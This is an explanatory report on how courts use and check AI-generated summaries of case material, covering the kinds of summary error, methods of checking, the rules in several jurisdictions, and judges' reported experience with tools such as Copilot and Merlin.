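# Checking AI-generated summaries in courts and tribunals: who checks, how long it takes and how much time is saved

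## What is an AI summary of a case, and what does it mean to check one?

An AI summary of a case is a short account of case material, written by a language model instead of a clerk, lawyer or judge. The original material, called the source record, may be a witness's testimony, exhibits, the parties' written arguments or an earlier court's judgment. Judges, court staff, lawyers and arbitrators (private decision-makers whom the parties appoint) use these summaries to navigate long files. Usually, a person, called the checker, must compare the summary with the source record before anyone relies on it.

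AI summaries are new to the courts. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals* describes the courts' use of AI as early and very limited, although 36.7 per cent of lawyers in a 2025 census there reported using AI in their work. Reducing backlogs is a major reason for using AI. In a review of the criminal courts in England and Wales, the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson urged them to adopt it for that reason, according to Szaniszlo's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*. The Ministry of Justice now plans to test AI assistants that summarise documents for Crown Court judges, and ministers believe these could save thousands of hours of preparation, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court*. Ministers gave that figure before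 the trial, so it reflects what they hope to save.

### What courts summarise, and what for

Summaries of evidence take the most work to make by hand. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) note in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* that a deposition transcript, the word-for-word record of a witness's sworn testimony before trial, often runs to hundreds of pages. The American judge Xavier Rodriguez (2025) describes the manual process in *Judging AI*. Someone senior decides whether to arrange the summary by date, witness or topic. A junior lawyer or assistant then searches the transcripts by keyword, reads the passages that turn up and condenses them, adding pinpoint citations (references to the exact page and line).

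Rodriguez tried using AI after a Texas election law trial with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He wanted help with the findings of fact, the part of a decision in which the judge sets out what happened, and he used AI summaries to locate testimony. He did not put AI-drafted text in any order he filed. He also thinks summaries and timelines can be useful before a hearing or scheduling conference, when the judge needs to know what the dispute is about but has not yet decided anything.

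Another use is drafting a judge's summing-up to a jury. In England and similar systems, the judge reminds jurors of the evidence before they begin to deliberate. An advocate told a committee of the UK Parliament that a written transcript of recorded evidence helps the judge do this effectively. *Expedited Criminal Justice*, by the software vendor eBriefReady, describes an unnamed judge who uploads her notes of the oral evidence, interview transcripts, agreed facts, witness statements and message logs, and receives a first draft of the summing-up. The account is marketing, and nobody has verified it. If judges do work this way, accuracy matters a good deal, because jurors only hear the summing-up and have little chance to test it.

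Judges can use summaries of the parties' submissions to write the part of a decision that records what each side argued. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall had to decide whether the British tax authority should hand over documents to a group of taxpayers. He used AI mainly to summarise the application, the response, the reply and a further exchange of submissions. An error in such a summary can lead a judge to address an argument that nobody made or overlook one that a party did make.

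Case-law summaries condense earlier judgments. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of test questions on judicial tasks from researchers in Seoul, says such a summary has to keep the statutes and precedents the court applied, its factual findings, and the chain of reasoning that led to its holding (the point of law the case decides). It treats evidence analysis as a separate task. The distinction also affects who can check a summary, because anyone can look up a published judgment, but only people with access to the case file can check a summary of testimony.

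### How a language model writes a summary

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. To summarise a document, it takes in the text and an instruction, then generates the summary one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. The document strongly influences which words are likely, so most sentences in a good summary are right. But no step in this process checks a finished sentence against the document. Guidance for judges in England and Wales describes a chatbot's output as the most likely combination of words, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, 2025).

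There are two common ways of applying such a model to a case file. One is to summarise the whole file. If the file is too long for the model to take in at once, the software can have it summarise each document and then write from those summaries. Rodriguez's vendor, Merlin, used this method when he asked for draft findings and conclusions on one claim. The model wrote 1,685 document summaries and then a 12-page answer based on them. Only two or three of the pages were relevant, and the answer covered parties whom the court had already dismissed from the case. Rodriguez attributed much of this to his own broad instruction, and a narrower one produced a far better 10-page answer. But the method also has a weakness, because any detail left out of the document summaries will be missing from the final answer, and any mistake in them becomes part of the material the answer is based on.

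The other way is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The user asks a question, a search program picks the passages in the file that seem most relevant, and the model writes an answer from those passages alone. Rodriguez compares this to an open-book exam. It suits questions such as "what did the witnesses say about curbside voting?", and because the software keeps track of the passages it supplied, it can link each sentence to a page and line. RAG reduces invented content but doesn't eliminate it. Farzi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which leading legal research tools with retrieval still produced false content more than 17 per cent of the time, though that study tested answers to legal research questions, not summaries of files.

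Retrieval also has a weakness that summarising the whole file does not, because the model never receives a passage that the search misses. Rodriguez prints two accounts of curbside voting, one from an intern who worked from a single witness on a single day, and one from Merlin, which drew on several witnesses. The intern's account includes testimony that the process can take more than 45 minutes. Merlin's account omits this figure and cites none of the transcript pages that the intern used. Even if every citation in Merlin's account is correct, a reader would not learn from it how long a disabled voter might wait.

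### Three kinds of error

People often call any AI error a hallucination, but definitions vary. The English guidance applies the term to any incorrect or misleading result. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of error detection that includes summaries of financial texts, divides hallucination into ten types, among them wrong numbers, lost negatives and dropped hedging. All ten concern claims that appear in the summary, so the list doesn't cover material facts the summary leaves out. Three narrower terms are more useful for checking. A fabrication is a statement with no basis in the source record. A distortion is a statement based on the record that changes its meaning, certainty or weight. An omission is something material in the record that the summary leaves out.

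The following witness statement is invented.

1. I was locking up the warehouse at about 9.40 pm on 4 March when I heard a crash.
2. I went to the loading bay and found the door broken.
3. A man in a grey jacket was standing beside it, and I took him to be Mr Doyle.
4. The light was poor and I did not see his face.
5. He walked off towards the canal.
6. Mr Doyle and I had fallen out over money the week before.

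So is this summary of it:

- **A.** The witness heard a crash at about 9.40 pm on 4 March and found the loading-bay door broken (lines 1–2).
- **B.** Mr Doyle was standing beside the door (line 3).
- **C.** The man was holding a crowbar (line 3).
- **D.** The man walked off towards the canal (line 5).

Statement C is a fabrication. The witness never mentions a crowbar, although crowbars and broken doors often appear together in the kind of text models learn from. Statement B is a distortion. The witness thought the man was Mr Doyle, but the light was poor and the witness did not see his face. The summary presents this as a definite identification. The summary also omits line 6. If Mr Doyle denies being there, his lawyer will want to suggest that the witness had a grudge, and a reader of the summary would not know that there was any basis for this.

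Whether line 6 is material depends on the dispute. If Mr Doyle had admitted being at the warehouse, the quarrel would matter much less. So a checker looking for omissions has to know what the parties disagree about as well as what the record contains. The kinds of error also overlap, because the summary leaves out line 4 too, and that omission is a large part of why B is misleading.

### Three kinds of check

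In a full re-reading, the checker reads the whole source record against the summary. With six lines this is easy, and the checker finds all three errors. It is harder with real transcripts, since the nine depositions in Farzi and colleagues' test set average about 3,760 lines each. Tired readers also miss things, so even a full re-reading may not catch every error. Its advantage is that the checker starts from the record and asks whether the summary should include each passage.

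A citation check starts from the summary instead and compares it with the passages it cites. In the example, this exposes the crowbar at once, because line 3 does not mention one. It may also expose the distortion. A careful checker will notice the words "I took him to be", but a hurried one will see Mr Doyle's name in line 3 and move on. The most telling words are in line 4, which the summary does not cite. The check will miss the omission, because nothing in the summary refers to line 6.

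Farzi and colleagues give a realistic example of a citation that only partly supports a summary. The summary describes a life insurance policy worth $10 million, but the deposition it cites supports only the amount and does not specify life insurance. Someone who checks only the number would miss the error. Summaries of case law can have similar problems. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sorts false legal citations into five broad categories and notes how hard each is to verify. These false citations include references that join the name of one real case to the citation of another, and accounts that alter a real case's holding. Checking the reference reveals the mismatch, but someone has to read the judgment to discover the altered holding.

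A sample check tests a random selection. Suppose the checker picks two of the four statements in the example at random and compares them with the record. Only one of the six possible pairs contains neither faulty statement, so the chance of picking at least one error is five in six. The chance is that high because half the statements are wrong. In a summary of 60 statements with a single error, a random sample of six has a one in ten chance of including it. Sampling is better for measuring how reliable a tool is in general than for protecting the person whose case contains the error. Like the citation check, it misses omissions if the checker samples only statements that are in the summary. A checker with many summaries can instead pick a few and re-read the full record behind each, which can reveal omissions in those few but not in the rest.

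Of the three kinds of error, only omission requires a checker to compare the summary with the whole record to reliably find it or rule it out. There is some evidence that language models also have difficulty detecting omissions. *TriBench-Ko* tested 13 models on 1,414 true-or-false items and found omission to be a dominant risk. The models judged statements that people had prepared, some with material deliberately cut out, so the test shows that models often fail to notice omissions, but it did not measure how often their own summaries contain them.

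### The review window and the checker's position

The review window is the time between the checker receiving a summary and someone relying on it. For a summary that helps a judge prepare for a hearing, the window ends when the hearing starts, or earlier if the judge has used the summary to decide which questions to ask. For a summing-up, it may be a single evening. A judge who will give a written decision later may have weeks, but other cases will fill most of that time, so the length of the window is a poor guide to the hours available for checking. People can also start relying on a summary without noticing, because they tend to accept a machine's output without testing it enough (automation bias) and the first account they read influences their later judgment (anchoring).

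How much a checker can do in that time depends on what they already know. A judge who heard the evidence remembers it and usually has notes. Reading the warehouse summary, she may notice that the quarrel over money is missing without opening the transcript. She can also catch errors in the transcript itself. In the Immigration and Asylum Chamber in Britain, the government's Justice AI Unit is piloting live transcription that turns evidence and argument into case notes and summaries, and someone who was in the room is well placed to notice a word that the software misheard. The judge in the eBriefReady account says that she needs about 30 minutes to check a summing-up after a week-long trial and, if that is true, it is because she sat through the trial. Memory is less reliable after 80 witnesses, and it fades while a decision is pending.

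A judge who has only the papers starts without that knowledge. In *VP Evans* there was no hearing, no oral evidence and no question of anyone's honesty, and Judge McNall gave these as reasons why the matter suited AI. The reasons are partly right, because everything he needed for a check was in the file and he didn't have to assess any witness's manner. But until a judge in that position has read the submissions, he has nothing to compare the summary with and can't tell from it whether an argument is missing. The same is true of a clerk who checks summaries for a judge, or an arbitrator who decides on documents alone.

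The English guidance lists summarising as a task for which AI may be useful, provided that someone takes care over accuracy, but it also says "Judges must always read the underlying documents." People use AI summaries to avoid some of the reading, but they may have to do that reading anyway to be sure that the summary has left nothing out.

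## What do the rules require of judges and court staff, and how much time do they allow?

Court authorities that allow AI generally want a person to check its output, and they hold the judge responsible for the result. They differ on how close the check must be, whether anyone keeps a record of it and whether the parties are told. They give little guidance on how long checking should take. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, California's court rules and the Council of Europe's guidelines don't specify how many hours or days to allow for checking a summary.

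### Who has to check

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2025 guidance is addressed to judges, tribunal members and their support staff, including clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers. The guidance, reproduced in full in EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, says judges are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". A judge who relies on a clerk's AI summary is therefore responsible for its mistakes. Judges should also discuss with their staff how they use AI and what they do to reduce the risks. The guidance sets no penalty for a judge who fails to check an AI summary.

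The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains a rule, 10.430, and a standard, 10.80, both in force since September 2025. The rule required every court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. The policy must require court staff to check AI output in all their work, and judges to check it in work outside their "adjudicative role", such as administration. When judges decide cases, the standard applies instead, and it says only that they "should" check. So a court attorney who summarises a witness's testimony with AI must check the summary, while checking is only recommended for the judge who uses it to decide what happened.

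The California standard covers material that others prepare for the judge, but it leaves open how much of the attorney's work the judge should repeat. Reading the testimony would certainly be a reasonable step. Asking the attorney whether she had checked the summary might be enough for a routine matter, and the standard does not rule it out for a serious one.

Arrangements in the US federal courts are even looser. A task force of judges and court staff sent interim guidance to the whole federal judiciary on 31 July 2025. The judiciary never published it, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story. The public knows its contents mostly from a letter that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent to Senator Charles Grassley. The guidance recommends that users "review and independently verify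 all AI-generated content or output". It treats both the people who use AI and those who approve its use as accountable for the work.

Local policies fill in some of the detail, and each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own, as Judge Rodriguez explained in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (Thomsen) reports that nearly a quarter of those who replied had no official policy on AI use. With so few replies, this figure is only a rough guide. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the task force, said in September 2026 that more guidance might come within the next year.

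### What the checker compares, and how closely

Besides telling judges to read the underlying documents, the English guidance requires that anything an AI tool provides "must be checked before it is used or relied upon". Together these duties come close to a full re-reading, but the guidance does not require judges to check the summary against the documents as they read. A judge could satisfy the wording by reading the documents on Monday and checking Thursday's summary from memory, or by reading the summary first and then going through the documents with its account already in mind. Only judges have the duty to read, so a clerk who checks a summary has only the general duty to make sure it is accurate. The duty to read has no exception for long files, so taken literally it would cover the whole transcript in a case like the Texas election trial.

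The federal guidance is broad but less definite. The word "all" seems to rule out checking only a sample, and "independently" presumably means that users cannot just ask the same tool whether its summary is right. Conrad's letter does not specify what users should compare the output with, though for a summary it would obviously be the source record.

California requires "reasonable steps to verify that the material is accurate", and then reasonable steps to correct any errors. An earlier draft from the Judicial Council of California would have required courts to review the material for "accuracy and completeness". The final text does not mention completeness, which is a real loss for summaries, because a summary of the warehouse statement could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the quarrel over money. The draft would have required the checker to look for that omission. A lawyer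 could still argue under the final text that a summary without a material fact is not accurate, but a checker who had looked up every cited line could reply that she had taken reasonable steps.

The most precise test for a summary is in the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. The guidelines, which are not binding, allow AI summaries of judgments, procedural documents and appeals if a judge verifies that each summary "faithfully matches the original". Being faithful requires more than being accurate. A summary is not faithful if it presents a doubtful identification as firm or leaves out the other side's best point.

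CEPEJ also calls for more thorough checks on some tasks than on others. It proposes that courts introduce AI in phases, using it first to extract names, dates and amounts, and then to index large files. Summaries come in the third phase, which a court should enter only after a positive evaluation of the earlier ones, and they need "comprehensive judicial verification". CEPEJ wants judges to take a critical and even dissenting attitude to the tool's output. It is particularly concerned about a "bubble effect", in which a judge is so impressed by the tool's apparent accuracy that she stops consulting the original documents.

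Brazil's binding resolution on the subject deals mainly with decisions. *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), calls for transparency and for human oversight, review and intervention by judges when courts use generative AI to help produce decisions. A passage that the news site Itabira Online quoted when the council approved the rules requires the judge to give an AI draft "interpretation, verification and revision". A draft decision normally sets out each party's arguments, so the duty covers a summary included in one. It is less clear whether the passage covers a summary that the judge reads only to prepare.

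### Whether anyone records the check or tells the parties

The southern Indian state of Kerala has the most demanding rule on records. A policy its High Court issued in July 2025 bars district judges and their staff from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. For permitted uses, courts must keep detailed audit logs, including the tools they used and how they verified the output, Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025) reported. If a senior judge later finds a mistake in a summary, the log can show whether anyone compared it with the transcript. Its usefulness depends on how much detail people record, because an entry such as "checked against the record" could describe a day's reading or a two-minute look.

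CEPEJ wants courts to document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making, and it gives parties the right to know which elements of a decision AI helped with. Neither provision covers checking, so a losing party could learn that AI had summarised the testimony behind a decision without learning whether the judge had checked the summary against the transcript.

Elsewhere, the parties might not be told that the court used AI. Judges in England and Wales "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, and the guidance does not require them to keep a note of their checks. The federal guidance recommends that users consider whether to disclose AI use, and to whom. In the District of Columbia's local courts, supervisors can choose whether to require staff to report their AI use internally (DC Courts, 2025).

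California requires disclosure only when a work that the court gives to the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". The draft would have required it when AI generated a "substantial portion" of the content. Under the final wording, staff who rewrite one paragraph of an AI-written document do not have to label it. Neither version requires a label on an internal summary that only the judge sees. Judges who use AI in deciding a case need only consider whether to disclose it, and only for content provided to the public.

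Some judges go further on their own initiative. In August 2026 Judge Sarah Smith of Madison County, Illinois, added a statement to her standing order (the general instructions a judge gives to everyone with a case in her court) that the court uses AI for tasks such as editing and summarising materials. She told the National Law Review, in *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*, that she already required lawyers to disclose some of their own AI use and thought it unfair to expect less of herself. A general statement like this at least gives a party a reason to ask whether AI summarised the evidence in their case, which they might not otherwise think to do.

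### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on organisations that supply or use AI systems, and the duties depend on what a system is for. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. One entry covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so it can apply to tools for arbitrators. The Act allows these systems, but their suppliers and users must meet strict requirements.

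Under an exception in Article 6, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for an assessment that a person will make. The supplier decides whether the exception applies and must document its reasoning, but regulators can disagree. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, give indexing, searching, text and speech processing, and translating documents as examples of preparatory work. The reason they give for the exception is that the output can have very little effect on the assessment that follows.

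The justification in the recitals counts against the view that summarising software fits, although a company selling it to courts could argue that summarising is a kind of text processing and that the judge still has to weigh the evidence afterwards. A judge will notice an indexing error when she reaches the wrong page, but if a summary turns "I took him to be Mr Doyle" into a definite identification, she will notice only if she goes back to the statement. Choosing which facts matter and restating them is also difficult to do without interpreting them, and the Annex III entry covers interpreting facts.

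So a summary of testimony that a judge uses to make findings probably does not count as preparatory. The exception more plausibly covers a summary of the parties' applications before a scheduling hearing, where the judge is not yet deciding what happened. If the company argues that a bad summary can do little harm because judges have to read everything anyway, it is relying on a thorough check, yet the exception would exempt the system from the duties in the Act that support such a check.

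Many courts use general AI products. In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed its contacts in 43 member states, and 33 replied. Of those, 46 per cent reported that their courts use generative AI, and 74 per cent of that group mentioned off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT. Summarising documents was among the most common uses. The maker of a general chatbot does not usually intend it for judges, but under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes a general system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A court service that set up a chatbot to summarise evidence could therefore take on those duties.

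Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly and disregard it when necessary. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It does not explicitly require the organisation to give them enough time, although a judge with 20 minutes for a 300-page transcript could reasonably say that she lacks support. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

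When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature, the Act normally requires two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, and the logs must show who they were. The Act sets neither requirement for court summaries.

None of these high-risk duties applies to courts yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

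### How much time the rules allow

The English guidance, the California rule and standard, the CEPEJ guidelines and the AI Act set no express deadline for validating an AI summary and no minimum time to spend on it. Conrad's letter mentions neither in the federal guidance.

Some of the rules specify when the check must happen, though California's do not. In England, it has to come before anyone uses or relies on the information. CEPEJ tells judges to review AI output thoroughly before they incorporate it into a judicial act or decision, which can be much later. Suppose a judge reads a summary on the morning of a hearing and uses it to choose her questions for a witness. Under the English wording, she should have checked it first. CEPEJ's instruction on incorporation would let her wait, because she has not yet put the summary into an act or decision, although its separate condition for summaries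 would still apply.

In practice, other rules determine how much time is available for checking. A time limit for decisions, such as the two-week limit in the immigration tribunal, also limits the time for any check that has to come first. California's constitution bars judges from drawing their salary while a case remains undecided more than 90 days after the parties have submitted it for decision. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a hearing within a reasonable time, which puts pressure on courts but sets no specific time limit.

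Limits like these cover the whole job and set aside no time for checking. A California judge who receives a summary on day 80 has at most ten days left, and in that time she also has to do the legal research, write the decision and deal with other cases. The deadline stays the same even if the summary was late or full of mistakes. If she runs short of time, the check is easy to shorten, because the decision will look the same without it.

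Courts are also under pressure to be efficient. CEPEJ wants generative AI to bring measurable improvements, including faster response times, and advises courts to keep the ability to return to their old systems if AI does not objectively improve the service. It recommends pilots in high-volume work such as payment orders and small claims, where all the evidence is in documents. The records in these cases are short, but the volume leaves little time for each one. CEPEJ also wants accuracy tested. Even so, if a court counts days to judgment, its figures will immediately show the time added by careful checking but not the errors prevented.

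### Is a loose duty a weakness?

There are good reasons not to prescribe the check in detail. Checkers differ in how much of the case they already know, and mistakes that would be serious in findings of fact can matter less in a summary used to plan a hearing. A fixed number of minutes per page would be too long for some summaries and too short for others, and judges might reasonably object to an administrator deciding how long they spend reading. A requirement to take "reasonable steps" leaves room for these differences and concerns. California also lets courts adopt stricter policies than the rule requires, so a court could require a particular method of checking, or protect time for it, in its own policy for staff.

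The rules are also loose enough that a quick look can count as a check. Someone who finds a summary plausible and looks up two citations can honestly believe that she has taken reasonable steps, especially if nobody has taught her that looking up citations won't reveal what the summary left out. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 61.1 per cent of judges said that they had not been offered AI training or did not know whether they had. The National Center for State Courts told Law360 that it knew of no state court system that required AI training for judges.

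Even under loose rules, judges remain responsible for their decisions, which gives them a reason to check summaries, but that incentive works only if somebody discovers the mistakes. A false citation is fairly easy to find because the other side can look it up. A missing line of testimony is harder to trace to the summary when neither party knows that the judge used one. Without a record of the check, an appeal court cannot tell whether the judge read the line and thought it unimportant or never saw it.

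Loose rules therefore do the least harm when they specify what to compare and the checker leaves some record of the comparison. CEPEJ's test of a faithful match with the original meets the first condition, and Kerala's logs partly meet the second. Neither depends on a fixed number of hours, but a court that adopted both would still have to give its judges enough time to do the comparison.

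## How have judges checked summaries in practice?

Two judges have publicly described how they used AI summaries on real cases. Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, did so in a decision, and Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, in an article about a trial he presided over. Both say that a person has to check what the software produces, but neither says how long the checking took. The only judge who gives a figure for checking time is anonymous, and her account appears on a software vendor's website. The evidence on the larger schemes, in Britain's immigration tribunal and the civil courts of Los Angeles, comes mainly from press reports and from the organisations that run the schemes or supply the software.

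### Five sets of submissions in a tax dispute

The First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) concerned eleven tax appeals with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers had used trusts that divided the year between a base in New Zealand or Mauritius and one in the UK, and the dispute was about relief under the tax treaties with those two countries. The taxpayers asked the tribunal to make HMRC, the tax authority, disclose five categories of documents, mostly old tax returns, forms and letters. McNall had to decide only which documents HMRC should look for and hand over, not whether anyone owed tax.

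His source record was only five submissions and their enclosures, and he gives no page count. He doesn't name the tool he used, but it was probably Microsoft's Copilot Chat, because he says that the judiciary's guidance at the time required judges to use it and that it keeps what they enter private.

McNall thought the application well suited to AI because it raised a self-contained procedural question, with no hearing, oral evidence or question of honesty. He also relied on a June 2024 direction in which the Senior President of Tribunals, who leads the tribunal judges, told them to make full use of tools that help to produce decisions swiftly. Another reason, which he didn't give, is that a mistake in a procedural order is usually easier to correct than one in a final judgment.

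The judge describes the check in a single sentence, saying that he treated the summaries "only as a first-draft" and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He lists all five submissions as documents he considered, which suggests that he read them. If he did, he was well placed to notice an argument missing from a summary. But he does not say whether he read them before or after the summaries, or whether he compared the two line by line. He dealt with the application on 12 August 2025 and released the decision on 22 August, so the check could have taken ten minutes or several days.

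He says he used the AI "principally" to summarise, so he may also have used it for other tasks, although he rules out legal research and says he weighed the arguments and framed the order entirely by himself. He included this account partly because an appeal tribunal had recently said, in *Medpro*, that a decision must show the judge's independent judgment.

The decision also shows that a summary can match its source and still repeat a claim that nobody has verified. McNall had not seen HMRC's Statement of Case, which sets out its side of the appeals. The taxpayers told him that it did not mention certain letters between HMRC and their former advisers, and this contributed to his doubts about how well HMRC had searched its files. An AI summary could have reported the taxpayers' claim accurately, and a check against their submissions would have confirmed that it had, without anyone opening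 the Statement of Case. McNall made clear that he was reporting a claim by writing that the document "is said" not to refer to the letters. A summary that dropped those two words would have presented the taxpayers' allegation as fact. When the source consists of the parties' arguments, the checker therefore has to make sure that the summary attributes each claim to the party who made it.

### A 5,000-page record in Texas

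Rodriguez's case, *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, was far larger. Advocacy groups, voters and an election official challenged about two dozen provisions of S.B. 1, a 2021 Texas election law. The transcript alone ran to more than 5,000 pages. After the court's IT department had vetted the vendor, Merlin, Rodriguez's staff uploaded about a thousand documents to a secure site. These included all the trial testimony, the exhibits, the parties' briefs and his own earlier orders.

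He first compared his staff with the software. In *Judging AI* he says he asked his law clerks and interns to summarise portions of the testimony and record their time. By a common estimate, an experienced lawyer or paralegal can summarise about 25 pages of deposition testimony in an hour, so 5,000 pages would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. His staff took much longer than that estimate. He attributes this to their wish to be exacting, but does not publish their times. Merlin answered a question about curbside voting within seconds.

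These times are for different tasks. The intern whose summary Rodriguez prints covered one witness on one day of the trial and cited five pages of transcript, between pages 704 and 709. Merlin could search everything, and its answer cites other parts of the transcript and a deposition. The two summaries cite none of the same pages, so a difference between them is not necessarily an error in either. Rodriguez says the comparison was not quite fair to the intern.

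Merlin did have access to the pages that the intern used, however, so it is reasonable to ask what its answer left out. Besides the 45-minute wait mentioned earlier, the intern recorded that a person who helps the voter must sign an oath under S.B. 1, the law that the plaintiffs were challenging. Merlin's answer does not mention the oath, though it includes a passage about drive-through voting, a separate method that Harris County offered in 2020. A checker who followed every link in the answer would not have learned about the oath.

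Rodriguez's chambers used the summary mainly to find testimony, so they did not need to follow every link. When an answer seemed shallow, they clicked through to the transcript for more detail. They were checking citations selectively, guided by their own sense of what was missing. This suits the purpose fairly well, because a distortion in the summary should not reach the ruling if a clerk reads the transcript passage before citing it. However, the clerk could still miss testimony that the software never points to. Rodriguez thought the intern's work would have been more useful if he had wanted text to put straight into an opinion.

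He does not report how many links his staff followed, how many errors they found or how long they spent, so the few seconds cover only the time it took to produce the summary. He acknowledges that the speed has to be weighed against accuracy and usefulness, which people still have to judge.

Rodriguez ran the drafting tests later, after his chambers had researched, written and published their findings on the claims in the usual way. He kept the published ruling out of the uploaded material so that the software could not copy it. He had an unusually good basis for checking the results because he already knew the right findings, which parties were still in the case and which testimony mattered.

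With that knowledge, he could see how little of the 12-page answer to his first prompt was relevant. He had asked about a restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots, but much of the answer was about other provisions of S.B. 1. On standing (whether a plaintiff has enough at stake to sue), it listed general ways in which organisations can qualify but did not say which organisations qualified to challenge this restriction. A reader new to the case could have found those pages impressive, because statements about other parts of the law may be accurate.

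Even comparing Merlin's answer with the published ruling would not have revealed one problem. The parties disagreed about which legal test applied, and Merlin used the one the plaintiffs had proposed. Rodriguez had chosen the same test, but he suspects Merlin used it only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. If he is right, Merlin could use the wrong test in a case where the losing side wrote more.

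For the second prompt, Rodriguez asked only for findings of fact. He named five plaintiff organisations and the officials they were suing, listed the topics to cover and asked for as many citations to testimony as possible. The answer was much better, with examples he describes as specific and accurate. One was that a teachers' union had cut back its canvassing and turned to texts, letters and phone calls, and another was that an official from the Texas Secretary of State's office could not say how close two people had to be for an interaction to count as "in-person". The answer still included some groups that were not on his list of plaintiffs, although their evidence may have been relevant.

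Much of the improvement came from what Rodriguez already knew. He says he had to include judgments and assumptions about the facts in the prompt. A judge who did not yet know the record well would have to do a good deal of reading before writing a similar prompt, and any calculation of the time saved should include that reading. Rodriguez does not say how long he spent on the prompts.

The wording of the second prompt raises another problem, which Rodriguez does not discuss. He asked for examples of the "difficulties and confusion" witnesses had experienced, and for conclusions showing how the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech. He did not ask for testimony from anyone who had understood the law or carried on as before. If the record contained such testimony, an answer that followed the prompt would tend to omit it, and a citation check would still confirm every example. This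 mattered little in Rodriguez's test, which he ran after the ruling, but a judge who used the same prompt before deciding would need to look for contrary evidence separately.

His chambers also use AI to check text written by people. A program called Clearbrief scores how well the cited source supports each sentence in a brief or an opinion, which points staff to sentences that may need another look. It has helped them check citations in drafts before publication. He doesn't say how often its scores are wrong.

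### Half an hour for a summing-up

The anonymous criminal judge on eBriefReady's website gives the figures that McNall and Rodriguez leave out. She says that drafting a summing-up after a week-long trial used to take her five to seven hours. With AI it takes five minutes, plus about 30 minutes to check. By her estimates, AI saves her about four and a half to six and a half hours per summing-up.

The account is marketing, and the company does not name the judge, her court or any case. It also does not say how many pages she uploads or list the errors she found. The same page offers "appeal proof" jury directions, which no software can guarantee. By contrast, McNall and Rodriguez put their names to their accounts, and Rodriguez prints enough of the output for readers to judge it themselves.

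Even if the figures are accurate, 30 minutes leaves little or no time to read the interviews, statements and messages behind the draft. At an ordinary reading speed of around 250 words a minute, a person can read about 7,500 words in that time, which might be enough to read the draft once. The judge must be comparing the draft mainly with her memory of the trial and opening the documents only when something looks wrong. This may catch many errors, because she heard the evidence days earlier.

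For the oral evidence, the software works from her notes, not a full transcript. If a witness made a concession in cross-examination that she did not write down, the draft will omit it too, and comparing the draft with her notes will not reveal the omission. Someone would have to remember the concession or go back to a recording.

During the five to seven hours the work used to take, the judge went over the whole case again as she collated the evidence, and she might have noticed that two witnesses disagreed about a time or that a message supported the defence. Half an hour with a finished draft gives her less opportunity to do that. The page acknowledges errors only for sentencing remarks, and warns that the AI may get the starting point or the range of sentences wrong. A judge can check those fairly quickly in published guidelines. Faults in the balance of a summing-up are harder to find,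 because no published document shows the right balance.

To support a claim like hers, a court would have to time several judges over a number of trials and have someone else compare the summing-ups with the evidence.

### The immigration and asylum tribunal

Judges at the tribunal that hears asylum appeals in Britain have been trained in a restricted version of Copilot and have official approval to use it when they prepare for hearings and write decisions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The tribunal's backlog had reached a record 104,400 appeals, nearly double the number a year before.

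The training materials encourage judges to have Copilot summarise the bundle, the file of documents that each party submits. The summary organises the evidence, outlines the case and gives a timeline of events. Copilot can also list the disputed issues and put them in a template for the decision. In a training video, the Senior President of Tribunals, Lord Justice Dingemans, described summaries that cover the background, the witness statements and the arguments. He said that judges arrive at the hearing better prepared and with a firm grasp of the issues because this work has already been done for them.

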